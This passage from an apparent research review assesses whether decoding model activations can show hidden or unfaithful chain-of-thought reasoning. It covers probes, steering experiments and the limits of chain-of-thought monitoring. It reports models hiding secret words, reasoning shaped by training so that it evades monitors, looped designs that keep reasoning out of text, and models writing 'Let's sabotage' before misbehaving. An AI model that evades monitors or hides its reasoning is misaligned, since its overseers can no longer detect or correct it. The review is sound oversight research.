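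Even an error rate of 1 percent per token would make the "any of 50 tokens" rule nearly useless. The rate for Opus was probably lower, since the 4 percent noise floor for ordinary coding transcripts corresponds to about 0.08 percent per token. But such errors aren't independent, as the two flagged conversations about designing evaluations show. They will cluster in conversations whose subject resembles what the auditor is looking for.

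The auditor could require two flagged tokens instead of one. With an error rate of 1 percent per token, this cuts the chance of a false alarm over 50 tokens from 39 to 9 percent, but it also cuts the chance of catching the content from 28 to 4 percent. Decoding the neighbours of any flagged token makes more sense, since claims that recur across adjacent tokens are more often true.

Even spacing is better than random sampling if the 20 tokens form a single sentence. Decoding every twentieth token takes 150 readings and always includes one from that sentence, whereas 150 random readings would miss it 37 percent of the time. However, the blackmail result suggests that decoding a token from the right sentence may not be enough.

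#### Choosing promising positions

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider about 10,000 readings the practical limit. That would cover every tenth token of a 100,000-token transcript, so most sentences would get at least one reading. The publicly released NLAs write shorter descriptions, averaging 130 tokens, which would reduce the text generated for those readings from 5 million tokens to 1.3 million.

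*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* tests whether an auditor can predict which positions are worth decoding. The researchers generated 4.7 million descriptions, one for every token in four datasets about prompt injection (instructions planted in text to hijack a model) and concealment. Another model judged whether each description was about the threat. On three of the datasets, only 1.3 to 30 percent of descriptions were about the threat.

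They then compared ways of ranking positions before decoding them. Some used the model's uncertainty, its attention or the size of its activations. The most successful usually relied only on the structure of the chat, such as whether a token belonged to the user's message or the reply, rather than on the model's computation. On the same three datasets, decoding the top 5 percent of positions achieved 95.8 percent of the success rate of decoding all of them.

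That saves an auditor a lot of work in finding a threat somewhere in a transcript. It helps less with matching a description to a particular reasoning step, because one relevant description was enough for success, wherever it appeared. The ranking was also trained on labelled examples from datasets that each put the threat in a fixed part of the conversation. A chain of thought has no markers showing where a user's opinion might have affected an estimate.

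In the same experiment, descriptions mentioned an injected instruction 13 to 66 times as often inside the instruction as elsewhere in the transcript. An auditor could calculate the same ratio for the piano tuners by comparing how often "the user has suggested B" appears at "one in eight" and at the other estimates. But an injected instruction is visible text, so text inversion could produce the high ratio. The researchers couldn't calculate a ratio for the concealed words, because the models hid them throughout the transcript.

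Averaging the activations over a sentence would give the auditor one reading per step. Bazzani and Mossing trained an NLA on averages over 4, 16, 64 or 256 tokens as well as on single tokens. It recovered secret words from wide averages better than an NLA trained only on single tokens did. However, if only one token in a 16-token sentence carries the content, averaging reduces its contribution to a sixteenth.

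### VERITAS

VERITAS, which Wang and colleagues introduced in October 2026, tracks activations across a whole chain of thought instead of reading isolated tokens. It saves activations at the ends of sentences and clauses, divides the chain into fifths, and averages the activations in each fifth separately for every layer. Every chain, whatever its length, becomes a grid with one cell for each combination of layer and fifth.

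The next stage finds words that help tell faithful chains from unfaithful ones. Wang and colleagues used questions with one chain of each kind. In every cell, they subtracted the unfaithful chain's average activation from the faithful chain's, then averaged the differences over the questions. Comparing chains for the same question reduces the influence of the question's subject matter.

The J-lens assigns each vocabulary token a direction at each layer, so the researchers could search about 2,000 candidate words for those whose directions best matched the difference. They used the top few in each cell as anchor tokens. On BonaFide, the most informative anchors included "text", "provided", "statement" and "assess".

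To score a new chain, VERITAS measures the cosine similarity between each cell's average activation and each anchor's direction. This is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. If $r_{\ell,p,w}$ is the similarity for layer $\ell$, part $p$ and anchor $w$, the method derives three kinds of feature:

- Map records where the anchors appear. For each cell, it averages the similarities of that cell's anchors, giving more weight to anchors that matched the original difference better.
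- Profile records which anchors appear. For each anchor, it averages the similarity over all the cells that selected it.
- Dynamics records how the similarities change from one part of the chain to the next, and from one layer to the next.

For changes along the chain, Dynamics compares each change with the previous one:

$$c_{\ell,p} = \cos\left(r_{\ell,p} - r_{\ell,p-1},\; r_{\ell,p-1} - r_{\ell,p-2}\right)$$

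$r_{\ell,p}$ is the list of similarities for all anchors in one cell. Suppose there are two anchors, and their similarities over three parts are (0.2, 0.1), (0.3, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.3). Both changes are (0.1, 0.1), so $c$ is 1. If the similarities returned to (0.2, 0.1) in the third part, $c$ would be −1. A simple classifier combines all the features to predict whether the chain is faithful.

#### Results

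Wang and colleagues tested VERITAS on BonaFide and the four parts of FaithCoT-Bench, using activations from Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. Its mean balanced accuracy was 0.749 with Qwen and 0.737 with Llama. The best alternative for Qwen was a method based on answer probabilities, which scored 0.655. The best alternative for Llama was a probe on the last token of the reasoning, which scored 0.644.

The grid also shows roughly where faithful and unfaithful chains diverge. On BonaFide, faithful chains matched the anchors best around layers 22 and 23 of Qwen's 36, and unfaithful ones near layer 17. On algebra problems, the later layers showed no difference between the two for the first 30 percent of the reasoning. After that, the match held steady in faithful chains but declined in unfaithful ones, dropping sharply at the end.

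Part of VERITAS's lead over the probes comes from the experimental setup. Of the 1,016 BonaFide chains, 87.5 percent are unfaithful. Wang and colleagues adjusted the VERITAS classifier for this imbalance but not the probes, so a probe that favours the more common label has lower balanced accuracy. AUC gives a fairer comparison because it doesn't depend on a classifier's decision threshold. Averaged over the five datasets, AUC with Qwen is 0.79 for VERITAS and 0.69 for the best alternative, and with Llama it is 0.73 and 0.69. VERITAS still leads, but for Llama the lead is about half as large.

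The language models that judged the text were also weak. They had 7 and 8 billion parameters, did not write out their reasoning, and averaged 0.575 and 0.502, where the second score is at chance level. Angdembay and colleagues got an AUC of 0.78 on the FaithCoT-Bench labels by giving GPT-4o-mini only the transcript. VERITAS averages 0.77 with Qwen and 0.71 with Llama on that benchmark. The two studies may not have used exactly the same chains, but a capable model that reads only the text appears to do about as well as VERITAS.

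#### Fifths of a chain are not steps

The piano tuner reasoning has five steps, four estimates and a final calculation, so a fifth of the text might happen to match one step. In a 200-sentence chain, each fifth would be about 40 sentences long. VERITAS can show that something changed towards the end, but it can't identify which estimate the user's opinion affected.

Wang and colleagues tried dividing each chain into three, five and seven parts on FaithCoT-Bench, and five gave the best accuracy. With seven, each part contained fewer readings, so the averages were noisier. Dynamics also became less accurate as chains got longer, because each fifth averaged over more changes of direction.

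VERITAS also doesn't compare decoded content with written content when it classifies a chain. It uses only the internal readings and learns which patterns of activation tend to accompany unfaithful chains, so its success isn't direct evidence that a mismatch between decoded and written content reveals them. Wang and colleagues made that comparison separately, by converting the word counts in each part of the text into the same token-based coordinates as the activations. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the internal and written trajectories were more alike in faithful chains, especially near the end.

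#### Re-reading another model's reasoning

The activations in this experiment mostly didn't come from the models that wrote the reasoning. Ten models produced the BonaFide chains, and four produced those in FaithCoT-Bench. Wang and colleagues gave each question and finished chain to Qwen3-4B or Llama-3.1-8B and recorded that model's activations as it processed the text.

When a model re-reads its own reasoning after the same prompt, it repeats the original computation and produces nearly the same activations. A different model's activations come from its own processing of the text. If one model settled on 100 piano tuners because of the user and a second model reads the first one's calculation, the second model's activations can reflect only what a reader could infer from the question and the text, so they can't contain the first model's reason.

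VERITAS therefore hasn't yet been shown to detect information missing from the transcript. BonaFide didn't require this, because every chain in the test followed a misleading hint and the label depended on whether the text acknowledged doing so. A model processing such an acknowledgement might well represent words such as "provided" and "statement" more strongly.

Llama-3.1-8B wrote some of the FaithCoT-Bench chains. If access to the internal state of the model that wrote a chain mattered, VERITAS should do better on those chains than on chains by other models, but Wang and colleagues don't report the scores separately. That comparison would be easy to make and would be more informative about hidden reasoning than the overall accuracy.

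### Tracking an answer through the reasoning

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, read activations from the same models that wrote the reasoning. They tracked which of four options a model would finally choose, which is easier to define than faithfulness. They used DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS-120B, and split each chain of thought into steps at paragraph breaks. The questions came from MMLU-Redux, a revised version of MMLU that mostly tests recall, and from GPQA Diamond, which requires more reasoning.

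The study tried three ways of predicting the model's final answer at each step. A probe predicted it from the activations up to that point. Forced answering made the model answer immediately. A monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and reported which option the model was leaning towards, or "N/A" if the text gave no clear sign.

The probe combined activations from many tokens and learned which ones to weight most heavily. For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Redux, it predicted the final answer with 87.98 percent accuracy, averaged over all positions. A probe that read one token at a time was 31.85 percent accurate, not far above chance. The model evidently doesn't keep its answer in readable form at every token. Cox and colleagues predicted answers from a single token, but they always used the last one before the reasoning, a fixed position that an auditor decoding an arbitrary token doesn't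 have.

Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when a model already has a confident answer but keeps writing as if it were undecided. Goodfire's summary of *Reasoning Theater* adds that "performative" doesn't imply deception. In one example, the question was what the phrase "New World Order" had meant. The probe gave option B a probability of more than 90 percent before the reasoning began, but DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times.

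To measure this across many questions, they compared how fast each method's accuracy rose through the reasoning:

$$\text{performativity} = \text{average of } \left|\Delta_{\text{probe}} - \Delta_{\text{monitor}}\right|$$

Each $\Delta$ is the slope of the accuracy curve over 5 percent of the chain. A value near 0 means that the text revealed the answer about as fast as it became readable inside the model. They calculated the same measure with forced answering in place of the probe:

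| | DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | DeepSeek-R1, GPQA Diamond | GPT-OSS, MMLU-Redux | GPT-OSS, GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe and monitor | 0.417 | 0.012 | 0.435 | 0.227 |
| Forced answer and monitor | 0.505 | 0.010 | 0.334 | 0.185 |

DeepSeek-R1 appears to settle easy questions early and work out hard ones as it writes. GPT-OSS shows the same pattern more weakly. The probes were less accurate on GPQA because they were trained on MMLU, but forced answering, which doesn't depend on that training, gave similar results. The instruction to answer "N/A" when unsure probably exaggerates the gap early in the reasoning, since the probe always had to guess.

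#### Changes of mind

Written reasoning often changes course with phrases such as "Wait" or "Let me reconsider", and an auditor can match these specific steps with internal changes. Boppana and colleagues first compared whole responses. In 215 of 522 responses to MMLU-Redux questions, the probe's confidence stayed at or above 90 percent throughout. These responses had 0.020 changes of course per step, compared with 0.045 in the others. A model therefore writes such phrases more often when its internal prediction is less certain.

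The match was much less reliable for individual steps. The researchers looked for shifts of at least 20 percent in the probe's top prediction and checked whether a written reconsideration occurred within ten steps. For DeepSeek-R1, reconsiderations were about twice as common after a shift as in stretches without one on MMLU-Redux, but not on GPQA Diamond. For GPT-OSS, the reconsideration tended to come before the shift. The results also changed substantially with different window lengths and thresholds.

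In some cases, the probe's prediction does change close to a relevant written step. On a question about Python syntax, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning first favoured the answer for Python 2, then said at step 38 that the question concerned Python 3, and the prediction changed at about the same time. But an auditor who saw a shift six steps after a written doubt couldn't assume from these results that the two were connected.

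#### When an answer is settled

A probe may also find an answer that the model hasn't adopted. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) raises this objection to the early predictions in *Reasoning Theater*. In its experiments on a calculation that involves carrying digits, probes could read the carries during the chain of thought. But when the researchers made the model answer directly at successive points, its preferred answer kept changing, and it usually settled on the correct one only near the end.

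*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio et al., 2026) also used the model's answer probabilities after each step, but found that the answer often settled in a single step well before the reasoning ended, after which its probability stayed the same. The difference may come from the tasks, since a long calculation needs its written intermediate results more than a recall question does.

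An auditor can connect decoded content with a reasoning step more reliably by measuring when the answer settles than by reading isolated tokens. In the piano tuner example, the auditor could stop the model after each estimate and make it answer. If the model chose B before writing any estimates and kept choosing it, the auditor would have little reason to link the user's suggestion to "one in eight" in particular. If the model switched from A to B only after that estimate, decoding the tokens just before "eight" would be worth the effort.

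## Whether the decoded content influenced the answer

The activation just before "eight" may encode the user's suggestion even if the model would have written "one in eight" anyway. An auditor can't determine from decoding alone whether the suggestion influenced the answer, because decoding reads the activation without changing it. Researchers test for influence by altering the encoded content and checking whether the output changes.

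### Encoded information and used information

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the paper that introduced the J-lens, describes a clear example of a concept that a model encodes but doesn't always use. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 passages that never named the language they were written in, such as Spanish. Some tasks required Sonnet to name the language or answer a question that depended on it, such as naming a famous author who wrote in it. Others required it to continue the passage or say whether the passage switched languages partway through. The language's name appeared in the J-lens about equally often in all these tasks.

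The researchers then swapped the J-lens directions for "Spanish" and "French" in the activations over the question. Sonnet called the language French and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed a French sentence the researchers had inserted. Across eight passages, when Sonnet named the language or answered questions about it, its answers matched the swapped-in language almost every time, while the swap hardly affected the other two tasks.

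An auditor who decoded "Spanish" during the continuation task would have read the activation correctly, but that representation wasn't controlling the continuation. Sonnet must have used the fact that the passage was in Spanish to continue it, so it evidently relied on another representation of that fact, much like the redundant routes described earlier.

A model can also use information that the lens doesn't show. When Sonnet continued a text with lines of roughly equal width, it broke the lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and replacing counts in the forties with counts in the sixties changed the answer from 46 to 65.

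### Replacing a spider with an ant

Swaps like these use the fact that the J-lens assigns every vocabulary token a direction at each layer. If $V$ is a matrix whose two columns are the directions for the old and new concepts, the swap changes an activation $h$ to:

$$h' = h + V\left(\sigma(c) - c\right), \quad \text{where } c = V^{+}h$$

Multiplying the activation by $V^{+}$, the pseudoinverse of $V$, gives the amount of each direction in it, and $\sigma$ swaps the two amounts. If an activation contains 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant", the new one contains 1 of "spider" and 5 of "ant". The part of the activation perpendicular to both directions stays the same.

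The researchers tried this on the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model has to identify the animal as a spider before it can answer, although the word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. After the swap, the model's top answer changed from 8 to 6.

The direction for "ant" might already contain some of "6", in which case the swap would have inserted the answer directly. To check, the researchers compared swapping the intermediate concepts with swapping the answers at different layers. The concept swaps took effect about 17 percent earlier in the stack of layers. This suggests that the model identified the animal before working out the number of legs.

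On 50 questions of this type, the swap produced the expected answer in 54 percent of trials for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Failed swaps are harder to interpret. In a related test on countries, months, animals and number words, swaps tended to fail when the original concept was only weakly present in the lens, and they worked least well for number words. The model may do arithmetic on small numbers in a part of its activations that the lens doesn't capture, or the lens directions for number tokens may not match the representation the model uses. The estimates in the piano tuner example are numbers, so a failed swap there would be only weak evidence that the decoded content didn't influence the answer.

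The researchers also represented each intermediate concept by an average activation and split it into two parts. The part built from J-lens directions usually accounted for 10 to 15 percent of the variance. Swapping only that part changed the answer as expected in 61 percent of 90 trials, while swapping the much larger remainder did so in 28 percent. The latter figure fell to 6 percent when they held the J-lens part fixed. A small part of a representation can have most of its influence on the answer, and an NLA could omit that part and still reconstruct the activation well.

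### Steering with an edited description

With an NLA, a researcher can specify the change in ordinary words. The verbalizer describes an activation, and the researcher edits the description. The reconstructor then turns the original description $z$ and the edited description $z'$ back into activations, and the difference gives a direction for steering:

$$\Delta = AR(z') - AR(z)$$

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\lVert h \rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}$$

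$\alpha$ sets the length of the added vector relative to the original activation. Any error that the two reconstructions share cancels out in the subtraction.

#### The rhyme experiment

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used this method on the couplet about the carrot, where the decoded text had suggested that Opus 4.6 planned to rhyme with "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, then steered only at the line break. With strong enough steering, Opus stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. In one version, the second line was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

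The steering succeeded only about half the time, and some of the lines were barely coherent. Completely replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus's rhyme. The same replacement worked consistently on Claude 3.5 Haiku, with an NLA at the layer where earlier research had found rhyme planning. The researchers suggest that Opus may hold the plan mainly at another layer or spread it over several tokens, or that the reconstruction may be too inaccurate.

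The edited description contained the words "mouse" and "house", so the vector may simply have made those words more likely. A J-lens swap on another couplet is harder to explain this way. After the line "The soldier marched into the night", the lens showed "fight" as the planned rhyme, and the model's next line ended with "coming fight". When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", the line ended with "morning light", so the planned rhyme had also influenced the word before it.

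#### The odd-number experiment

The experiment in which a formula rewarded Opus for even numbers also avoids this problem, because changing "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions didn't add a number or the word "odd". Without the formula, Opus always gave the odd number that the user asked for.

They decoded the token that closed the formula's tag, where the reward was most strongly encoded, and averaged the steering vectors from five descriptions. They added the average at that token only, and repeated the procedure ten times with new descriptions. Opus gave odd numbers more often with the averaged vector than with a random one, and all its answers were still numbers.

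Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret this as a change in what Opus believed about the reward. But the vector may only have erased the information about the reward, since Opus gives odd numbers when it has no such information. A random vector is a weak control for this, because it is unlikely to disrupt the part of the activation that encodes the reward. A better test would let Opus choose any whole number. If it believed that even numbers were penalized, it should favour odd ones, but if it had lost the information, it should return to its usual mix. Either result would show that the reward had influenced the answer, which is all that premise 3 requires.

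The behaviour is also brittle. How often Opus gives even numbers changes with the size of the reward, small details of the prompt and numerical details of how the model runs. The researchers could not reproduce the behaviour on the public API, the service through which outside developers use the model. The result is therefore evidence about one artificial set-up, and only weak evidence about how Opus treats rewards in general.

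### Tracing the source of an answer

An attribution graph uses gradients to estimate how much each internal feature contributed to a particular output. In its system card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic describes using one to study the case of the rigged tool, which returned 492 when the right answer was 491. An initial analysis had found features related to bugs and deception, so the investigators wanted to know whether Opus intended to deceive when it reported 491.

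In the graph, the tool's output activated a feature for numbers ending in 92, which favoured the answer 492. A competing feature for numbers ending in 91 was already active while Opus read the problem and influenced the answer more strongly, which fits the decoded text.

The deception features became active on tokens after Opus had written 491. An activation oracle applied to the next token also described the response as deceptive, but a representation that first arises after "491" can't have caused the model to write it. The graph is only an estimate, so a more direct test would be to suppress the early "91" feature and see whether Opus then reported 492.

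#### Answer thrashing

Anthropic also used an attribution graph to study answer thrashing, its term for a model repeatedly switching between two answers. In the published example, Opus had to find the area of a triangle. It repeatedly calculated the correct answer, 24, but kept writing 48. Its written reasoning included complaints that this was accidental and a joke about being possessed by a demon. Its final answer was 48.

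The problem was mislabeled in the training data, so training had rewarded Opus for answering 48. Anthropic often saw answer thrashing on mislabeled problems. The graph traced the answer to a feature that promoted "48" and was already active while Opus read the problem. An activation oracle applied to a token in the problem statement described a classic geometry problem whose "standard answer is 48".

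Together, these findings are good evidence that Opus had memorized the wrong answer. The training label is especially useful because it doesn't depend on interpreting activations. The chain of thought showed that the final answer didn't come from the calculation, but in it Opus attributed the error to a slip. In this case, the decoded text helped explain a conflict that readers could already see.

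### Shared concepts and their effect on the answer

Case studies don't show how often decoded content influences an answer. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang and colleagues measured the influence of internal concepts in five models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, using four datasets of maths, logic and science questions. Each model answered every question once directly and once after writing a chain of thought. For each model, the researchers kept only the questions on which it gave the same answer both times.

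They saved the activation at the answer in both runs and used one sparse autoencoder to split each activation into features, which they treated as concepts. They then removed the features that appeared in both runs from the direct run and measured how far the probability of the answer $\hat{y}$ fell:

$$\Delta p = P(\hat{y} \mid r) - P(\hat{y} \mid r')$$

$r$ is the activation in the direct run, and $r'$ is the same activation without the shared features. If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.3, $\Delta p$ is 0.6.

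The two runs generally used similar concepts, but the degree of similarity predicted $\Delta p$ poorly. When similarity was above its median, $\Delta p$ was above its own median 54 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected if similarity and $\Delta p$ were unrelated.

Removing the shared features lowered the probability far more than removing the same number of random features found in only one run, and nearly as much as removing the most active ones. The effect was usually greatest in middle-to-late layers. It was spread across most layers in the Qwen models but concentrated in a few in Llama-3.1-8B, so intervening at a single layer could easily miss it.

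The experiment doesn't fully support Wang and colleagues' view that a large $\Delta p$ is evidence of faithful reasoning. Both runs ended in the same answer, and the activations came from the position of that answer. Some of the shared features may just represent the answer, and removing them would lower its probability even if the written reasoning had no influence. The random features don't control for this, because they came from outside the shared set.

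### Controls for a steering vector

A steering vector can also change an answer by disturbing the model in some general way. In the maths evaluation described earlier, the researchers edited the references to Carmichael numbers that seemed to explain why Gemma had answered 561 instead of 6. When they steered with the difference, Gemma answered 6.

But vectors made in the same way from other problems also corrected this answer 17 percent of the time. The researchers then tried 65 problems that seemed likely to respond to steering. A vector made from the problem's own description corrected 11 of them, and a vector from a randomly chosen other problem corrected 10. The content of the edit apparently made little difference, so the correction of 561 to 6 is weak evidence that the description had identified Gemma's mistake.

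Editing a false description can also produce a vector that changes the model's answer. If the decoded text included a claim that the user taught the piano, an auditor could change it to a claim that the user hated pianos. The reconstructor might turn that edit into a vector that lowered the model's estimate, even if the original activation had encoded neither claim. Adding content shows that the model responds to it, but the auditor has to remove the content from the original run to find out whether the original answer depended on it.

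To test whether the suggestion about the piano tuners influenced the answer, the auditor should edit the description decoded at "in", because the activation there produces "eight". If the suggestion did influence the answer, changing "the user has suggested B" to "the user has suggested A" should lower the estimate of piano ownership, and changing it to C should raise it. A general disturbance probably wouldn't move the estimate in opposite directions. The auditor should also remove the suggestion without replacing it, and compare all the results with those from equally long vectors based on unrelated edits. Each version needs many samples because the estimates vary from run to run even without edits.

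A successful test would support that reading of the activation. It wouldn't confirm other claims in the same description, such as that the model wants to please the user. Auditors would need to know how often interventions based on decoded text outperform control vectors across many ordinary transcripts before relying on readings they can't test individually.

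## What the check adds when chain-of-thought monitoring fails

Developers already monitor chains of thought, usually by having another language model read them. This takes little compute and often works, so decoding activations as well is worthwhile only if it reveals something a reader of the text would miss.

### Why written reasoning should reveal a plan

The main argument for chain-of-thought monitoring is based on models using their written reasoning as working memory. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, point out that a result from a late layer can get back to an early layer only if the model writes it down as a token. A model therefore has to write to complete any task that takes more successive steps than its layers allow. If planning a sophisticated cyberattack takes that many steps, some of the plan has to pass through the text, where a monitor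 can read it.

Models also write down reasoning that they could have done silently. Some have written "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" before misbehaving. Korbak and colleagues consider this tendency useful but less dependable than a model's need to write out its reasoning on hard tasks, because training could remove the tendency.

Monitoring doesn't require fully faithful reasoning. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) calls for legibility (a person can follow the text) and coverage (the text contains all the reasoning the model needed for its output). *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) allows chains of thought to include irrelevant steps and, on tasks that pose no danger, to leave out some of the model's reasoning.

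The argument fails if the model can do the task without writing, if the text omits what matters, if training has shaped the text, or if the reasoning happens in vectors that never become text.

### Tasks that need no written reasoning

A model that can reach its answer in a single forward pass doesn't need to write down its reasons. Its chain of thought may only justify an answer it already has, as on the easy recall questions where DeepSeek-R1 kept deliberating after a probe could decode its answer. Korbak and colleagues add that some harmful actions may take little reasoning, and that fewer tasks will require a chain of thought as models do more within their activations.

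A translator could help here, as it did in the rigged-tool case, because the reasons for the answer must be somewhere in the activations. Results on harder material are much weaker. For example, the open-weight NLAs often did no better than a plausible story about a maths problem.

### Necessary reasoning that omits what matters

Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that a chain of thought is monitorable when the model needs it to reach the answer. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, found exceptions. In one of their tasks, Qwen3-8B had to choose among ten thyroid conditions using 22 facts about a patient, such as age, sex and laboratory values. Bürger and colleagues counted the chain of thought as necessary if the model had less than a 1 percent chance of giving the correct diagnosis when it answered immediately.

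They then deleted one fact from the prompt and compared how often the model was right with and without it, sampling up to 2,000 chains of thought for each version. If these rates are $p_{\text{with}}$ and $p_{\text{without}}$, the fact must have influenced at least this share of the correct answers:

$$R = \frac{p_{\text{with}} - p_{\text{without}}}{p_{\text{with}}}$$

If the model is right 50 percent of the time with the fact and 40 percent without it, $R$ is 20 percent. Across cases where deleting the fact lowered the model's success rate by more than 8 percentage points, $R$ averaged 19 percent for the patient's sex and 24 percent for an entry labelled "query on thyroxine". Models often repeated all the patient's details at the start of their reasoning, but a judge found that they almost never used either fact in the argument that followed.

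Post-hoc rationalization can't explain these omissions, because the model couldn't have reached the diagnosis without its chain of thought. The omitted fact might still have affected the answer separately, after the reasoning was complete. To test this, the researchers took reasoning written without the fact and inserted the fact only at the point where the model had settled on its answer. This reproduced about 7 percent of the total effect for the patient's sex and 14 percent for the thyroxine entry, so most of the influence worked through the reasoning.

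Bürger and colleagues suggest that monitoring is reliable only when the model has to devote many consecutive steps to what the monitor is looking for. A fact that slightly biases many steps about other things may never appear as a reason. This is a hypothesis, and the largest model they tested had 31 billion parameters. Using a patient's sex in a diagnosis is legitimate, so the result concerns undisclosed influence, not misbehaviour.

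Their experiment can't identify which individual answers the fact influenced, and they hope interpretability methods will eventually do so. A translator is an obvious candidate, but this may be one of the hardest cases for it. Decoded text that mentions a female patient would be weak evidence of influence, because the prompt already gives her sex. If the influence consists of small shifts across hundreds of tokens, it may not be encoded strongly enough in any single activation to appear in the decoded text.

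### Reasoning that training has shaped

Rewarding only correct answers puts no direct pressure on how the reasoning looks, so the chain of thought can include things that training penalizes in the answer, such as an intention to cheat. This may change if the developer also rewards reasoning for being short, inoffensive or written in a certain style. Training on the final answers can also affect the reasoning somewhat, because the same weights produce both. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites a finding by Baker and colleagues that training against a chain-of-thought monitor produces reasoning that evades it.

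OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol and stresses the need for auditing techniques that go beyond its chain of thought.

A translator has an advantage here because rewarding certain wording in the chain of thought doesn't directly reward hiding anything in the activations. It is encouraging that decoded activations from Claude Mythos 5 referred to graders the model never mentioned in writing, but this doesn't show how well a translator works after a developer has trained the chain of thought to look harmless. A direct test would decode the same model's activations before and after such training, and the translator should still find what the chain of thought no longer mentions.

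### Reasoning in vectors that never become text

A looped model passes its activations through the same layers several times before it chooses a token. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, describe Ouro, a family of such models. If $M$ is the whole stack of layers and $h^{(0)}$ represents the input tokens, each loop computes:

$$h^{(t)} = M\left(h^{(t-1)}\right)$$

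A stack of 24 layers applied four times gives a model 96 successive layers of computation before it writes each token. The model can then complete more tasks between one token and the next, which weakens the argument from necessity. Developers have a practical reason to use this design, because Ouro models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters match ordinary models with 4 and 8 billion on most benchmarks.

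At least one frontier model may already use looping. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*, describes a report by The Information that OpenAI used it in part of GPT-6 Astra. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues said the report had caused undue alarm and that OpenAI had limited looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Several safety experts were less worried about Astra than about other companies taking the method further.

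*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* suggests translating recurrent activations back into text that a monitor can read. This is partly possible with Ouro, which is trained to predict the next token after every loop, so its output layer can convert each intermediate state into likely tokens. However, these tokens are guesses about the next word and don't explain it. An NLA or oracle might provide more, but one trained on activations from the first loop might not work on the fourth, so researchers would have to test it on each loop. The closest evidence so far comes from maths that ordinary models did without writing it out, where translators performed poorly.

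### Monitoring applied to activations

A model can sometimes reason without writing its reasoning down, but it can't compute anything without activations. If this unwritten reasoning takes a similar form across many tasks, a translator trained to decode activations on some of them could learn to decode it on others. It should also be harder for a model to hide information from a translator than to leave it out of the written reasoning, because the model still has to represent the information to use it.

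The argument for reading chains of thought also depends on people being able to understand them. Korbak and colleagues expect this by default, because models learn to write from human language. There is no similar reason to expect a translator to decode activations accurately, so it may fail in the same cases as a text monitor. For example, an influence too diffuse to appear in the written reasoning may also be too diffuse to decode from the activations.

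A translator can also learn to omit the same thing as the model it reads. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* tests oracles on models that had learned to hide a secret word. In the clearest case, an oracle trained on the original model named the word 94 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for oracles trained on models hiding a different word and 35 percent for those trained on a model hiding the same word. Training a translator on the model under audit therefore gave the worst result here. The differences were smaller for models that had learned to refuse to discuss the word.

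*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* argues that a monitor reading both the transcript and a description decoded from the activations can outperform one reading the transcript alone only on claims the transcript doesn't settle. The paper also tests how precise these descriptions are, using a Qwen2.5-7B natural language autoencoder whose reconstructor stands in for a human reader. An activation's own description matched it better than descriptions from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. But when the alternative was the same description with one claim made false, such as "copyright" instead of "trademark", the original matched better only 60.2 percent of the time. With 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, that is hard to distinguish from chance.

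All the altered claims were about the conversation, so results for claims about the model's own processing could be better or worse. But an auditor needs similar precision to distinguish a user's suggestion that determined the estimate from one that the model represented but did not use.

### False alarms when unfaithful reasoning is rare

Suppose a detector is right about 75 percent of faithful chains of thought and 75 percent of unfaithful ones, similar to the balanced accuracy of VERITAS. A developer runs it on 10,000 transcripts, of which 1 percent are unfaithful. It flags 75 of the 100 unfaithful chains, but also 2,475 of the 9,900 faithful ones. The share of alarms that are correct is:

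$$\frac{0.75 \times 0.01}{0.75 \times 0.01 + 0.25 \times 0.99} \approx 0.03$$

About 97 percent of the alarms are therefore false. The same detector looks much better where unfaithful reasoning is more common:

| Unfaithful chains | Alarms per 10,000 transcripts | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,550 | 3% |
| 10% | 3,000 | 25% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 75% |
| 87.5%, as in BonaFide | 6,875 | 95% |

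Each alarm multiplies the odds that a chain is unfaithful by 0.75/0.25, or 3. If 1 percent of chains are unfaithful, the odds start at 1 to 99, and four independent alarms on the same transcript would raise them to 81 to 99, still slightly below even. Decoding more tokens wouldn't provide independent alarms, because the readings come from the same translator and largely the same text.

The detector would have to flag fewer than 0.8 percent of faithful chains, instead of 25 percent, for half its alarms to be correct. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues flagged 4 percent of ordinary coding transcripts for evaluation awareness. That is a different target, but as an illustration, if a detector of unfaithful reasoning had the same false-alarm rate and still caught 75 percent of unfaithful chains, 16 percent of its alarms would be correct.

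### Investigation and continuous alarms

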